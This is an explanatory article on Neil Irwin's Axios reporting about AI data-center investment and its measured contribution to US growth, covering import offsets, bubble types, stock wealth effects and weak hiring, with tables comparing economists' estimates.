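# Neil Irwin's Axios reporting on AI investment, US growth and the bubble question

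## Who is Neil Irwin, and what has he reported about the AI boom?

Neil Irwin is chief economic correspondent at Axios, an American news website, and lead author of Axios Macro, its daily email newsletter on the economy and economic policy. His subjects include the AI boom, in which a few very large technology companies are racing to build data centers full of the specialized chips that run AI. Share prices have climbed as they build.

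The sums are large enough to matter for the whole US economy. Capital spending by Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft rose from $31 billion a decade ago to $359 billion in 2025, according to Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026). In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) reported a projected 2026 total of more than $800 billion for those four companies plus Oracle, an amount that would exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time. Economists disagree about how much this spending adds to US growth and whether it will ever pay off. Irwin reports on that debate mostly using official data and other people's estimates.

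Neil Irwin covered the economy for newspapers for two decades before reporting for Axios. He spent 13 years at The Washington Post as a reporter and columnist and led its coverage of the global financial crisis, according to Big Think's *Neil Irwin*. From 2014 to 2021 he was a senior economic correspondent at The New York Times, where he was a founding staff member of The Upshot, the paper's site for analytical and explanatory journalism. His two books are *The Alchemists*, about the world's central bankers during the financial crisis, and *How to Win in a Winner-Take-All World*, about managing a career in the modern economy. *The Alchemists* was a bestseller and, according to Economic Strategy Group's *Neil Irwin*, was shortlisted for the Financial Times business book award.

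Irwin writes Axios Macro with Courtenay Brown, an economics reporter who covers the global economy, central banks and financial markets, according to her author page, Axios' *Courtenay Brown*. A May 1, 2026 article on the "K-shaped" economy, in which some households pull ahead while others fall behind, appears on both reporters' author pages. AI is a smaller part of Irwin's output than his place in this debate might suggest. His author page, Axios' *Neil Irwin*, listed five stories from the week ending May 1, all about the Federal Reserve (the US central bank) or its research. A story from that week reporting that the AI boom had helped first-quarter growth was on Brown's page.

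### How to read an Axios article

Axios articles are short. The September 19, 2025 edition of Axios Macro covered two unrelated stories in 968 words, by Axios's count (Axios, 2025). Writers build each item from bullet points under stock labels. "By the numbers" introduces statistics and "What they're saying" introduces quotations. Interpretation usually goes under "Between the lines", and objections under "Reality check" or "Yes, but".

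This format leaves little room for a columnist's argument, so Irwin's judgment shows mainly in how he frames the material and which caveats he adds. In the lead item of that September edition, for example, he asks why hiring had nearly stopped while stocks set records. He takes the explanation from Neel Kashkari, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, who pointed out that a data center takes many people to build and few to run. The job figures come from official statistics and surveys. But Irwin cites no source for the central claim, that much of the economy was "treading water" apart from AI-related investment, which is his own reading of the data.

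The caveats matter as much as the headline, partly because they can be lost when an article is shortened. Axios ran this material three times in two days, first in Axios Macro, then on its website as Axios' *The AI boom is great for stocks, not so much for jobs* (2025), and then in Axios AM, co-founder Mike Allen's morning newsletter. The first two versions end with a "Yes, but" passage explaining that nobody can be sure how much of the weakness in hiring comes from AI and how much from a slowing economy, and quoting Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, on both possibilities. The Axios AM version, in which Axios (2025) names Irwin as the writer, omits that passage, so anyone who read only that version would think he was more certain than he was.

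The web version also includes interviews that two other Axios reporters, Maria Curi and Ina Fried, did with a White House adviser and a Democratic senator. So even where Irwin is clearly the author, some of the reporting is by colleagues.

### Which articles are Irwin's

Axios published all of the items below. "Confirmed" means that a byline or a credit in the text names the writer.

- August 4, 2025: *Behind the Curtain*, "The AI super-stimulant". A column by Allen and his fellow co-founder Jim VandeHei, who credit Irwin by name for one figure, on the growth of tech investment.
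- August 6, 2025: *For AI and stock bubbles, the party has to stop sometime*, on stretched share prices. Author unconfirmed.
- September 19, 2025: Axios Macro, "Booming investment, slumping jobs". No byline, but Axios AM credited much of the same text to Irwin a day later.
- September 20, 2025: Axios AM, "AI boom for stocks, not jobs". Irwin, confirmed.
- September 20, 2025: Axios' web version of the same article. No byline; Irwin's by its shared paragraphs.
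- October 3, 2025: Axios Markets, a separate newsletter, on debt as a sign of a bubble. Author unconfirmed.
- October 30, 2025: *The AI boom isn't going anywhere*, on data center spending as a prop for the economy. Author unconfirmed.
- February 6, 2026: *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger*, on company spending plans for 2026. Author unconfirmed.
- February 27, 2026: Axios Macro, "How AI complicates things for the Fed". Author unconfirmed.
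- June 6, 2026: *Revenge of the AI bubble*, on companies discovering what AI costs them. Author unconfirmed.
- Summer 2026: Axios Macro, on the difficulty of finding AI in the growth data. Author unconfirmed.
- August 12, 2026: *Quantifying the AI boom crowding-out effect*, on the spending that AI investment displaces. Author unconfirmed.
- October 23, 2026: *AI economic research is getting really good*, on AI as a tool for economists. Irwin, confirmed.
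- October 26, 2026: *Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance*, on the dangers of leaning on that tool. Irwin, confirmed.
- November 17, 2026: *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy*. Brown, confirmed.

Irwin's confirmed writing on the investment boom therefore consists of one article, in several versions, and one figure in somebody else's column. The two signed pieces from October 2026 are about AI doing economists' work, not the investment boom. None of the articles about a bubble has a confirmed Irwin byline, so their arguments can be attributed only to Axios. Irwin may well have written some of the unsigned Axios Macro items, alone or with Brown, but the newsletter has two regular writers, so an item's appearance there is weak evidence that either of them wrote it. The dates also don't establish when he began covering the boom.

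### The economics behind the claims

Capital spending, or capex, is the money a company spends on long-lived assets such as buildings, servers and chips. The companies that spend the most on AI are the hyperscalers, which run the largest cloud data centers and are chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta. The Axios total for 2025 covers those four, while Van Nieuwerburgh adds Oracle and gets more than $400 billion for the same year, so comparing totals requires checking which companies each one includes.

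Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of what a country produces in a given period. Statisticians can add it up from the spending side:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

A new data center in the United States counts as investment, and so do the servers inside it. The GDP formula subtracts imports because its other terms already include them. When an American company buys chips from Taiwan, investment and imports rise by the same amount, so GDP doesn't change, an effect called the import offset. Axios explained in February 2026 that the formula subtracts imports because GDP is meant to capture domestic output. The subtraction does not mean that buying the chips shrank the economy.

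No term in that equation isolates AI, and the national accounts have no separate line for it. Federal Reserve Board economists Paul Soto, Mason Thieu and Jeffrey Allen raised this problem in a paper that Axios Macro covered in summer 2026. Writers usually use the investment categories "information processing equipment" and "software" instead. These include AI servers, but also office laptops and payroll programs that companies would have bought anyway.

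US growth figures are normally annualized, meaning they show how much growth there would be in a full year if the pace of one quarter or half-year continued. In the August 2025 column, Irwin reported that investment in information processing equipment and software rose at a 25% annual rate in the first half of the year, compared with 1.2% for GDP. The actual increases over those six months were about 12% and 0.6%. Dollar amounts are annualized too, so when Axios put business investment at a "$4.3 trillion annual rate", that meant spending of a little under $1.1 trillion in the quarter, multiplied by four.

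A growth rate alone says little about how much a category matters, because a tiny category can double without anyone noticing. For that, economists use the contribution to growth, the percentage points of GDP growth that one category of spending accounts for:

contribution to growth ≈ share of GDP × growth rate of the category

If a category of investment makes up 5% of GDP and grows by 10%, it contributes about 0.5 percentage point to GDP growth. In a $100 economy, the category grows from $5.00 to $5.50, and GDP rises to $100.50 if nothing else changes. If 30 cents of the extra 50 went on imported equipment, investment still contributes 0.5 point, but imports subtract 0.3, so the net gain is 0.2. Both figures are correct, but 0.5 is the contribution before subtracting imports and 0.2 is the contribution after. Much of the disagreement over AI and growth comes from people confusing the two.

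The same half a percentage point is a sixth of all growth in an economy growing by 3%, and half of it in an economy growing by 1%. A headline about AI's share of growth therefore partly reflects how weak growth was in the rest of the economy.

In the August 2025 column, Allen and VandeHei confused how much tech investment contributed to growth with how large it was. They cited Neil Dutta of the research firm Renaissance Macro, who had found that this investment contributed more to growth that year than consumer spending did. But they also wrote that a small number of companies "are spending more than the 340 million American consumers", which is wrong by a wide margin. Household consumption makes up roughly two-thirds of US GDP and is dozens of times larger than the nearly $400 billion of capital spending in the same column. Dutta compared how much each had increased. Consumer spending is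 much larger but had barely grown, while tech investment had grown very fast.

Contribution figures also don't show what would have happened without the AI boom. They record where growth showed up, but some of the land, labor and credit that went into data centers would have gone into something else. The February 2026 article made this point under "Reality check", using the example of a plot of land that might have held a warehouse. An estimate of the economy without the boom is called a counterfactual. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) attempted one by running the data center buildout through the Federal Reserve's own model of the US economy. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, warned that this was one model and not the definitive truth. Counterfactuals always depend on a model, whereas contributions can be read off the published accounts.

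### Two kinds of bubble

A bubble is a period when asset prices or investment far exceed what later earnings can justify. Investors may pay too much for shares, or companies may build more physical capacity than customers will pay to use. American Affairs' *Understanding the LLM Bubble* (2026) distinguishes overvaluation in the stock market from overinvestment by the companies behind large language models (the technology in chatbots), and argues that the United States has both. Amazon founder Jeff Bezos has described the data center boom as an "industrial bubble" rather than a financial one, Fortune (2025) reported, and expects people to be glad of the computing power afterwards. Bezos is not a neutral judge, since Amazon is one of the biggest builders, but the distinction doesn't depend on his opinion.

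Either kind can occur without the other. Investors can overpay for a company whose data centers are full, and its shares then fall while the data centers keep running. A company can also build too many data centers while its other businesses earn enough to keep its share price up. So a drop in the stock market is poor evidence of idle data centers, and busy data centers do not show that the shares are worth their price. It is more useful to compare share prices with profits, and capacity with paying demand and the time until the chips become obsolete.

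In the August 2025 column, Scott Rosenberg, Axios' managing editor for tech, described the technology industry's usual cycle of overbuilding, glut, shortage and renewed overbuilding. Memory chips went through it in the early 1990s, and internet connections did around the dot-com crash.

Debt can spread the damage from overbuilding beyond the companies that overbuild. When hyperscalers paid for data centers from their own cash flow, their shareholders would have borne most of the loss from a glut. Van Nieuwerburgh finds that hyperscalers increasingly use leases, joint ventures and private credit (loans from investment funds rather than banks). These arrangements also expose outside investors and lenders to the risk that a data center loses its main tenant, or that its equipment is worth little when the lease ends.

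## How much has AI spending added to US growth?

### The claims of 2025

In his August 2025 Axios column, Irwin reported that investment in information processing equipment and software grew at an annualized rate of 25%, while GDP grew at 1.2%. This tech category made up about 4% of GDP, so it contributed about 1 percentage point to GDP growth (0.04 × 25 = 1), leaving about 0.2 point for the rest of the economy.

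Neil Dutta's comparison with consumer spending uses the same arithmetic. Consumer spending is about two-thirds of GDP, so it contributes 1 point when it grows at 1.5%. If it grows more slowly than that, a small category growing at 25% contributes more. The August column wrongly treated that contribution as the total amount spent. A magazine article from the Richmond Fed, one of the Federal Reserve's regional banks, made the same mistake in describing AI investment as "a larger contributor to overall economic activity than consumer spending".

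In a post on X on September 27, 2025, Jason Furman calculated that the same 4% of GDP had accounted for 92% of growth in the first half of the year and that, excluding it, GDP had grown at an annual rate of 0.1%, as Lichtenberg reported in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half* (2025). Furman warned that this doesn't show how fast GDP would have grown without the boom, because interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, and other industries would have grown faster. He guessed, in "very rough terms", that this extra growth might have replaced about half of what the boom contributed.

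The August column had already included stronger claims. It quoted the writer Derek Thompson saying that "GDP is only growing because of AI capex", and asserted at the end that nobody disputed that AI investment accounted for the vast majority of US growth. Like Furman's 92%, these claims did not account for imports.

### How much the companies are spending

By February 6, 2026, Axios could also draw on the companies' own budgets, in which Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend about $650 billion in 2026, up from $359 billion in 2025. Total US business investment, including all buildings, machines and software, was running at $4.3 trillion a year. Axios acknowledged that connecting one company's decisions to GDP is usually a mistake, since even Walmart's US sales are only about 2% of consumer spending, but it treated AI as an exception. Joe Brusuelas, chief economist at the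 accounting firm RSM, told Axios that if the companies spent what they planned, growth would probably beat the 2.2% that forecasters expected for 2026.

The $650 billion is about 15% of $4.3 trillion, but that overstates the four companies' share of US investment, because they build all over the world. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) cites estimates that about half of the world's data center capacity is in the United States. Company totals also include land, which GDP doesn't count as investment, and a lot of spending unrelated to AI. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff note that Axios Macro covered in summer 2026, reports that servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment at the end of 2025. Much of the rest was for warehouses and deliveries.

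The February article's caveats included the import offset and the risk that AI spending would displace other investment, partly by raising borrowing costs. There is now some evidence of displacement. According to Fortune (2025), the research firm Pantheon Macroeconomics noted in December 2025 that private fixed investment was rising only because of AI. In *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, Baker (2026) points out that investment in structures other than data centers has been falling since the start of 2025, and that businesses in many places can't find construction workers. Other possible causes include deportations, which Baker also blames for the worker shortage, and high mortgage rates, which have held back home building.

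The companies have raised their plans since February. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts the four companies' combined guidance at $720–740 billion as of late October:

- Amazon: $220 billion, up from $200 billion in January.
- Alphabet: $195–205 billion, up from $175–185 billion.
- Microsoft: $170 billion, up from an estimated $140 billion or more.
- Meta: $135–145 billion, up from $115–135 billion.

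They had spent more than $515 billion of this by the end of September, including over $210 billion in the third quarter. Microsoft's figure had been $175 billion in July, but outside suppliers were late delivering data center capacity.

Higher prices probably explain part of the increase. Baker reports that prices for computers and related equipment, which used to fall, rose at a 13.1% annual rate in the third quarter of 2026. GDP growth is adjusted for inflation, so paying more for the same servers adds nothing to it.

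The 2025 total also depends on which companies and 12-month periods are included. The Federal Reserve's data tables (2026) for the staff note use purchases of property and equipment from company filings, which total about $376 billion for the four companies. Replacing Microsoft's calendar-year figure with its figure for the fiscal year that ended in June 2025 lowers the total to just under $358 billion. That is so close to the $359 billion in Axios that the Axios figure may well mix fiscal and calendar years. Adding Oracle and CoreWeave, a smaller data center company, raises the total to about $422 billion.

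Leases also affect the spending totals. Fitzgerald's growth rate implies that the four companies spent about $114 billion in the third quarter of 2025, while the Federal Reserve's tables show $97 billion. The most likely reason is that the Federal Reserve counts only purchases, while some companies include long leases in their own capex figures. For 2026, the data company FactSet's estimate is nearly $800 billion because it includes finance leases (long leases that accountants treat much like purchases) and customers' prepayments, according to EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026).

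### Subtracting the imports

None of these totals measures how much the United States itself produced. On July 28, 2026, Axios Macro used the Federal Reserve staff note to explain the difference between spending and production. In the last quarter of 2025, investment in software, data centers, power facilities and computers added 0.75 point to annualized GDP growth. Net imports (imports minus exports) of computers, peripherals and parts subtracted 0.61 point, leaving a net contribution of only 0.14 point.

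In the newsletter's figures for the first quarter of 2026, AI spending contributed 0.73 point to growth after subtracting net imports. The Federal Reserve's tables show that software contributed 0.53 point, computers 0.59, data center buildings 0.03 and power facilities 0.03, for a total of 1.18. Subtracting 0.45 for net imports leaves 0.73. These figures are easier to misread than those for late 2025 because the newsletter also lists the 0.45, and a reader who subtracted it from 0.73, as in the sum for late 2025, would get 0.28.

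The table applies the same sum to every quarter since the start of 2025, in percentage points of annualized growth.

| Quarter | Investment | Net imports | After imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 0.99 | −0.49 | 0.50 |
| Q2 2025 | 1.02 | −0.01 | 1.01 |
| Q3 2025 | 0.43 | −0.01 | 0.42 |
| Q4 2025 | 0.75 | −0.61 | 0.14 |
| Q1 2026 | 1.18 | −0.45 | 0.73 |
| Average | 0.87 | −0.31 | 0.56 |

On average, imports offset a little over a third of the investment, but the share ranged from almost nothing to four-fifths across quarters, so a single quarter is a poor guide. Shares of growth are even less reliable. GDP grew at only 0.5% in the last quarter of 2025, according to Axios' *U.S. economy grew 2% in the first quarter, helped by AI boom* (2026), so AI-related investment accounted for 150% of growth before subtracting imports and 28% after.

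The import adjustment is rough. Trade statistics don't show whether a business or a household bought an imported computer, so Soto and colleagues count only a portion of computer imports, equal to the share of capital goods in imports of capital and consumer goods. They also leave out imports of networking, electrical and cooling equipment. The newsletter cites research by Michael Waugh of the Minneapolis Fed, which found that AI-related products made up 23% of US imports in 2025, up from 15% in 2023, and that computer hardware was only about half of them. But Soto and colleagues also leave communications equipment out of investment, so it isn't clear that their estimate is too high.

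In an item headlined "AI's hidden boost," Axios Macro suggested that AI may play a bigger role in the economy than the headline statistics show. For domestic production, that is mostly wrong, because GDP correctly excludes equipment made abroad. The boom does matter more than GDP shows for things GDP doesn't measure, such as the country's computing capacity.

AI investment's direct net contribution to US growth was close to zero in the third quarter of 2026, because imports of AI equipment offset the spending. Menzie Chinn, an economist, compared the two in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) and found that they were about equal. *Imports of AI equipment lowered US GDP growth in the third quarter* (2026), an article in the Russian business newspaper Kommersant, counted only the imports. It cited an estimate by the firm Euler that they took about 1.5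 points off growth that quarter, and wrongly concluded that AI investment was holding the economy back.

That zero may be a little too low. Imported equipment may be stored before it is installed, and until then it counts as inventory rather than business investment. Kommersant linked the surge in imports to tariffs on polysilicon products that were due on December 4, which would have given companies a reason to stock up. James Hamilton, who writes Econbrowser with Chinn, found in *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) that rising inventories were the biggest change from the previous quarter.

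### Why the estimates range from 0.2 point to 1 point

Three other groups of economists have published estimates, and they differ mainly because they count different things.

*Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026), a St. Louis Fed study, measures how much investment in hardware, software, research and development, and new data centers added to US growth. CFO Dive (2026) reported that the contribution was 0.97 percentage point in the first three quarters of 2025, compared with 0.81 for tech investment at the height of the dot-com boom in 2000. Neither figure subtracts imports. CFO Dive attributed the whole 0.97 point to artificial intelligence, but the categories also include a lot of ordinary business technology.

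Carpinelli and colleagues at the Bank of Italy use the same category as Irwin and Furman but subtract tech imports. That leaves a contribution to growth of almost 0.3 percentage points in the first quarter of 2025, 0.6 in the second and 0.2 in the third.

Pantheon Macroeconomics (2026) put the direct boost at about 0.2 point in May 2026. It said the number was so low because companies import much of the equipment and not all tech investment is for AI.

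| Estimate | Period | What it counts | Imports subtracted? | Percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubinton and Patro | Q1–Q3 2025 | Hardware, software, R&D, data centers | No | 0.97 |
| Soto and colleagues | Q1–Q3 2025 | Software, computers, data centers, power facilities | Yes, computers and parts | 0.64 |
| Carpinelli and colleagues | Q1–Q3 2025 | Information processing equipment and software | Yes, tech imports | About 0.4 |
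| Pantheon Macroeconomics | May 2026 | AI investment only | Yes | About 0.2 |

Much of the disagreement is over software. Companies were buying more of it every year long before ChatGPT, and nobody knows how much of the recent growth in software spending is due to AI. Removing software from the Federal Reserve staff's figures lowers the average contribution after imports from 0.56 point to 0.21, about the same as Pantheon's estimate. Excluding all software is too strict, since some of it is AI, but the result suggests that the true figure is between 0.21 and 0.56.

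The treatment of imports matters almost as much. In Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (August 2026), Chinn compared investment in the Irwin and Furman category with imports of computers and semiconductors. Except in the second quarter, Chinn wrote, the effect "seems like a wash". The Federal Reserve staff get a higher number partly because they subtract only some computer imports and no semiconductor imports.

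All of these methods could also understate AI's contribution. Carpinelli and colleagues at the Bank of Italy warn that statisticians may misclassify some AI servers as supplies used up in production, which would leave them out of investment. The accounts may also not fully capture the profits American companies such as Nvidia make on chips they design at home and manufacture abroad. The economists therefore tried a second approach, adding up the output of the tech industries themselves, including cloud services from data centers that are already running. By that measure, tech contributed 0.5 point in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.7 in the second, a little more than their estimate from investment. But this measure covers the whole tech industry, not just AI.

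### Which of the early claims hold up

Irwin's 25% is close to the later figure. In the newer data that Carpinelli and colleagues use, the category grew at 36% in the first quarter of 2025 and 20% in the second, or about 28% on average. The estimate of GDP growth for the half-year has also risen, from 1.2% to about 1.6%.

On those numbers, the category contributed about 1.1 of the 1.6 points of growth, or roughly 70%. Carpinelli and colleagues report that the investment firm Evercore ISI also got 70% before subtracting imports. So Furman's 92% now looks too high, but a category that makes up 4% of the economy still accounted for most of the growth before subtracting imports. After subtracting them, its share of growth in that half-year was a little under 30%.

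Dutta's comparison is now close to a tie. Consumer spending added 0.4 point to growth in the first quarter and 1.7 in the second, an average of just over 1 point, compared with about 1.1 for tech investment. If we subtract tech imports, consumer spending added more than twice as much as tech investment. This is somewhat unfair to tech, because households also buy imported goods and the consumer figure still includes them. By the third quarter, consumer spending added 2.4 points and tech investment added 0.2 after imports, a gap so large that the unfairness hardly mattered.

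The vast majority of US growth in the first nine months of 2025 came from sources other than AI, so claims that GDP was growing "only" because of AI are wrong. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that tech investment accounted for around 20% of growth over that period after adjusting for imports, and their rounded quarterly figures imply a share closer to 15%.

In September 2025, Irwin wrote that the economy apart from AI-related investment was "treading water". This was a better description of hiring than of output. GDP grew at about 4.4% that quarter, and AI-related investment contributed only 0.4 percentage points of that, according to Federal Reserve staff figures. Irwin could not have known this, because the government did not publish the quarter's GDP figure until December.

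The February 2026 forecast of stronger growth has been more accurate so far. The latest estimates put growth at 2.5% in the first quarter of 2026 and 2.2% in the second (Wiseman, 2026, *US economy grew a solid 2.2% in the second quarter, government says*), and at 4.3% in the third. The companies have also spent more than they planned. But investment and imports nearly cancelled out in the third quarter, so the direct effect of building data centers explains very little of that 4.3%.

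## How do AI stock gains reach the wider economy, and who benefits?

The AI boom adds to spending through rising share prices as well as data center construction. People whose stocks have gained value tend to spend more even if they don't sell any, because they feel less need to save. Economists call this the wealth effect, and it applies to homes too.

### The JPMorgan estimate

On October 17, 2025, Axios' *JPMorgan: 30 AI stocks driving $180 billion in consumer spending* (author unconfirmed) covered an estimate by Abiel Reinhart and Michael Feroli, economists at the bank JPMorgan. They calculated that 30 AI-linked stocks had added $5.2 trillion to US household wealth in a year. Using past research on how people respond to such gains, they estimated that this would raise annual consumer spending by $180 billion. The rate they assumed follows from those two numbers:

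$180 billion ÷ $5.2 trillion ≈ 0.035, or about 3.5 cents of extra spending a year per dollar of wealth

The $180 billion was 0.9% of consumer spending, which rose 5.6% over the same 12 months, before adjusting for inflation. AI stocks therefore accounted for about a sixth of the increase. Reinhart and Feroli concluded that the effect was meaningful but that the gains "probably only account for a minority" of the growth in consumption.

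The $180 billion is an estimate rather than observed spending, and it depends on an assumed spending rate that economists disagree about. Bivens gives about 2 cents as the standard estimate in *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S.*, a briefing for the left-leaning Economic Policy Institute. Chodorow-Reich, Nenov and Simsek (2021) estimate 3.2 cents in *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy*. Bernard Yaros of the consultancy Oxford Economics puts the rate at 5 cents, up from less than 2 in 2010, according to Ma (2025) in *It's getting harder to separate the stock market from the economy*. The table applies each rate to the same $5.2 trillion.

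| Estimate | Cents per dollar | Extra annual spending | Share of the year's increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bivens | 2 | $104 billion | 9% |
| Chodorow-Reich and colleagues | 3.2 | $166 billion | 15% |
| Reinhart and Feroli | 3.5 | $180 billion | 16% |
| Yaros | 5 | $260 billion | 23% |

Even at the highest rate, other causes account for more than three-quarters of the increase. A rate above the older estimates has some support. In the Atlanta Fed paper *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption*, Mitra and Rapach (2026) also find that spending has become more responsive to stock wealth over time. Yaros expects the trend to continue because retirees, who live partly off their savings, are a growing share of the population.

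Ma also describes Yaros's estimate as a 0.05% rise in spending for every 1% rise in stock wealth, and wrongly treats that as equivalent to 5 cents per dollar. Bivens puts household stock wealth at about $40 trillion, so a 1% rise is $400 billion. Five cents per dollar of that is $20 billion, or 0.1% of consumer spending, which is twice the 0.05% Ma gives.

A more basic objection is that stocks and spending may rise together just because the economy is doing well. *Revisiting the Wealth Effect* (2025), a post on the investor Barry Ritholtz's blog, asked for persuasive evidence that bull markets cause people to spend more. A good candidate is the study by Chodorow-Reich and colleagues, which compared how national stock prices affected local job markets in areas with different levels of stock ownership. Where people owned more stock, a rising market increased employment and pay in businesses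 that serve local customers, but had no effect on employment in industries that sell to the rest of the country. A general upswing would probably have increased employment in both.

The $180 billion is also an increase in the level of spending. If AI stocks held steady, households could keep spending the extra money, but it would no longer add to growth. To provide the same boost the next year, the stocks would have to gain another $5.2 trillion. However, Reinhart and Feroli counted only 30 companies and noted that enthusiasm about AI may also have raised the prices of other stocks and real estate.

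### Who owns the gains

Furman calculates that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Their combined value more than tripled, while the rest of the market rose by about half. According to the Axios article *AI vs. the rest of the economy* (Phillips, 2026), technology companies made up roughly 40% of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, in October 2026. The share was closer to 50% with Meta and Amazon, which S&P classifies elsewhere. Some of these companies have little to do with AI, so the shares only approximate AI's weight in the market.

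Stock ownership is even more lopsided. The top 10% of households own 88% of the stocks that households hold outside retirement accounts (Liverance, 2026, *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead of 4 in 5*). In a Federal Reserve survey, only 19% of families owned stocks directly in 2025, and their typical holding was $30,000 (Beren, 2026, *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025*).

As a rough illustration, suppose the top 10% also received 88% of JPMorgan's $5.2 trillion. With about 130 million US households, that is around $350,000 for each household in the top tenth and $5,300 for each of the rest. At 3.5 cents per dollar, a household in the top tenth would spend an extra $12,000 a year, and any other household less than $200. The real gap is probably smaller, because retirement accounts spread stock ownership more widely and rich people tend to spend less of each extra dollar.

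The same Federal Reserve survey shows the results of several years of rising markets. Median net worth among the richest tenth of families rose 31% between 2022 and 2025, to $3.6 million (Rugaber, 2026, *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds*). The youngest families became poorer over the same period, and more Americans fell behind on their debts.

Small investors share in the boom. Ma cites a 2025 survey in which more than 54% of Americans earning between $30,000 and $79,999 said they were investors. But they may not own enough stock to change how much they spend. Ma also cites research by Moody's, which found that the top 10% of earners accounted for half of all consumer spending in the second quarter of 2025. Axios used this concentration to explain why spending had held up while consumer confidence was at levels typical of a recession.

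### Why stocks could boom while hiring stalled

In a September 2025 article, Irwin argued that AI investment can lift profits and share prices without creating many jobs, because it requires computing power, electricity and highly skilled software engineers, "but not great masses of workers." The S&P 500 had just set its 27th record of the year, yet employers had added only 27,000 jobs a month between May and August, compared with 168,000 a month in 2024.

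The other figures in the article, as Axios published it online, pointed to a job market that was weakening without collapsing:

- Unemployment was 4.3%, low by historical standards.
- Hourly pay had risen 3.7% in a year, down from 4.2% in the 12 months to November 2024.
- Workers put their chances of finding a new job, if they lost theirs, at 45%, the lowest since the New York Fed began asking in 2013.
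- In a survey of chief executives of big companies, 38% planned to cut jobs over the next six months, and 89% expected stable or higher capital spending.

The last two numbers don't justify the headline on another web version, Axios' *Companies are choosing AI investment over hiring, big raises*. "Stable or higher" includes companies that weren't increasing their investment, and the survey results don't show whether the companies cutting jobs were the ones spending more on AI.

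Neel Kashkari's original version of this argument includes a step that the Axios articles leave out. In *Three Questions* (2025), the Minneapolis Fed president suggested that the boom had raised the neutral interest rate, the rate that neither stimulates nor restrains the economy. Data centers promise high returns, so investors are willing to fund them at higher interest rates. Those rates make apartment buildings less worthwhile to build, so money moves from industries that employ many people to industries that employ few. On this account, AI investment creates few jobs itself and reduces hiring elsewhere.

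Kashkari was less certain than the quotation in Axios suggests. He offered two other explanations for the high stock prices: investors might not yet have reacted to the weakening economy, or they might be counting on tariff inflation to fade and the Fed to cut rates. He wrote that all three explanations could be true at once. He also cited an estimate by Minneapolis Fed economists, not mentioned in Irwin's article, that lower immigration explained between a third and a half of the slowdown in job creation.

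Later data on investment fit Kashkari's account. Ma (2026) reports in *U.S. economy hits pivotal milestone* that spending on data centers and other information-processing hardware had overtaken investment in housing by September 2026. Furman reports that construction of commercial and other nonresidential buildings, apart from data centers and power facilities, fell by 13% in a year after adjusting for costs. Neither figure proves that AI caused the shift.

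Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, find that data centers lead to lasting increases in local employment and in the number of businesses, with the strongest effects on construction in the early years. The claim that data centers need few workers is therefore a little too simple. But some of the workers hired may have left jobs elsewhere, so local gains don't necessarily raise national employment.

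Irwin wrote that if AI makes the economy more productive, average incomes should rise, but moving workers into new jobs could be "extraordinarily painful." He compared this to the China shock of the early 2000s, when a surge of imports from China raised average American incomes but devastated many manufacturing towns. His warning that a gain for the country can be a disaster for particular places is reasonable, but the comparison isn't evidence that AI was already having this effect, and he didn't claim it was. He closed by cautioning that general economic weakness might explain much of the slow hiring, though Powell thought companies might also be using AI in place of some new graduates.

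Kashkari doubted that AI was replacing workers, according to Kitco's *Fed's Kashkari says he's skeptical AI is replacing workers* (October 2025). In a later interview covered by PYMNTS's *Minneapolis Fed CEO Neel Kashkari Says AI Infrastructure Investment Has Kept Economy Strong*, he said AI hadn't led to layoffs but might have slowed hiring, because businesses expecting productivity gains didn't want to take on people they might not need. His explanation depends on what employers expect AI to do, while Irwin's depends on how few people it takes to run a data center.

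### Does the argument fit the 2026 job market?

Hiring is still very weak. US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, while economists had expected a gain of 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) lists revised gains of 3,000 in September and 144,000 in October. The three-month average is therefore 47,000, somewhat better than in the summer of 2025 but far below 2024. GDP grew at a 4.3% annual rate in the third quarter, so the combination of solid growth and little hiring that Irwin described during the slowdown has continued since it ended.

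The US economy lost jobs in November, but the reasons are harder to establish. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that unemployment fell to 4.0% largely because people left the labor force, which has shrunk by a million in a year. If weak demand for workers were the only cause of the job losses, unemployment should have risen. Carl Weinberg of the research firm High Frequency Economics called the report "awesomely strong" and argued that employers couldn't add many jobs because most people who wanted one already had one.

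Slow wage growth is evidence against that view, because employers competing for scarce workers would normally have to offer bigger raises. Hourly wages rose by only 3% in the year to November, less than inflation of 3.7%. Most plausibly, both the supply of workers and the demand for them have weakened, and AI investment can be only part of the reason.

The figures for individual industries are also inconclusive. Manufacturing gained 13,000 jobs, which Rainey attributes partly to AI investment, and construction gained 8,000. Leisure and hospitality lost 31,000, though spending by wealthier stockholders ought to support employment there. One month's data could easily be misleading, and economists found this jobs report hard to reconcile with other indicators, according to Global News' *U.S. saw surprise November job losses as economists still expect rate hike* (2026).

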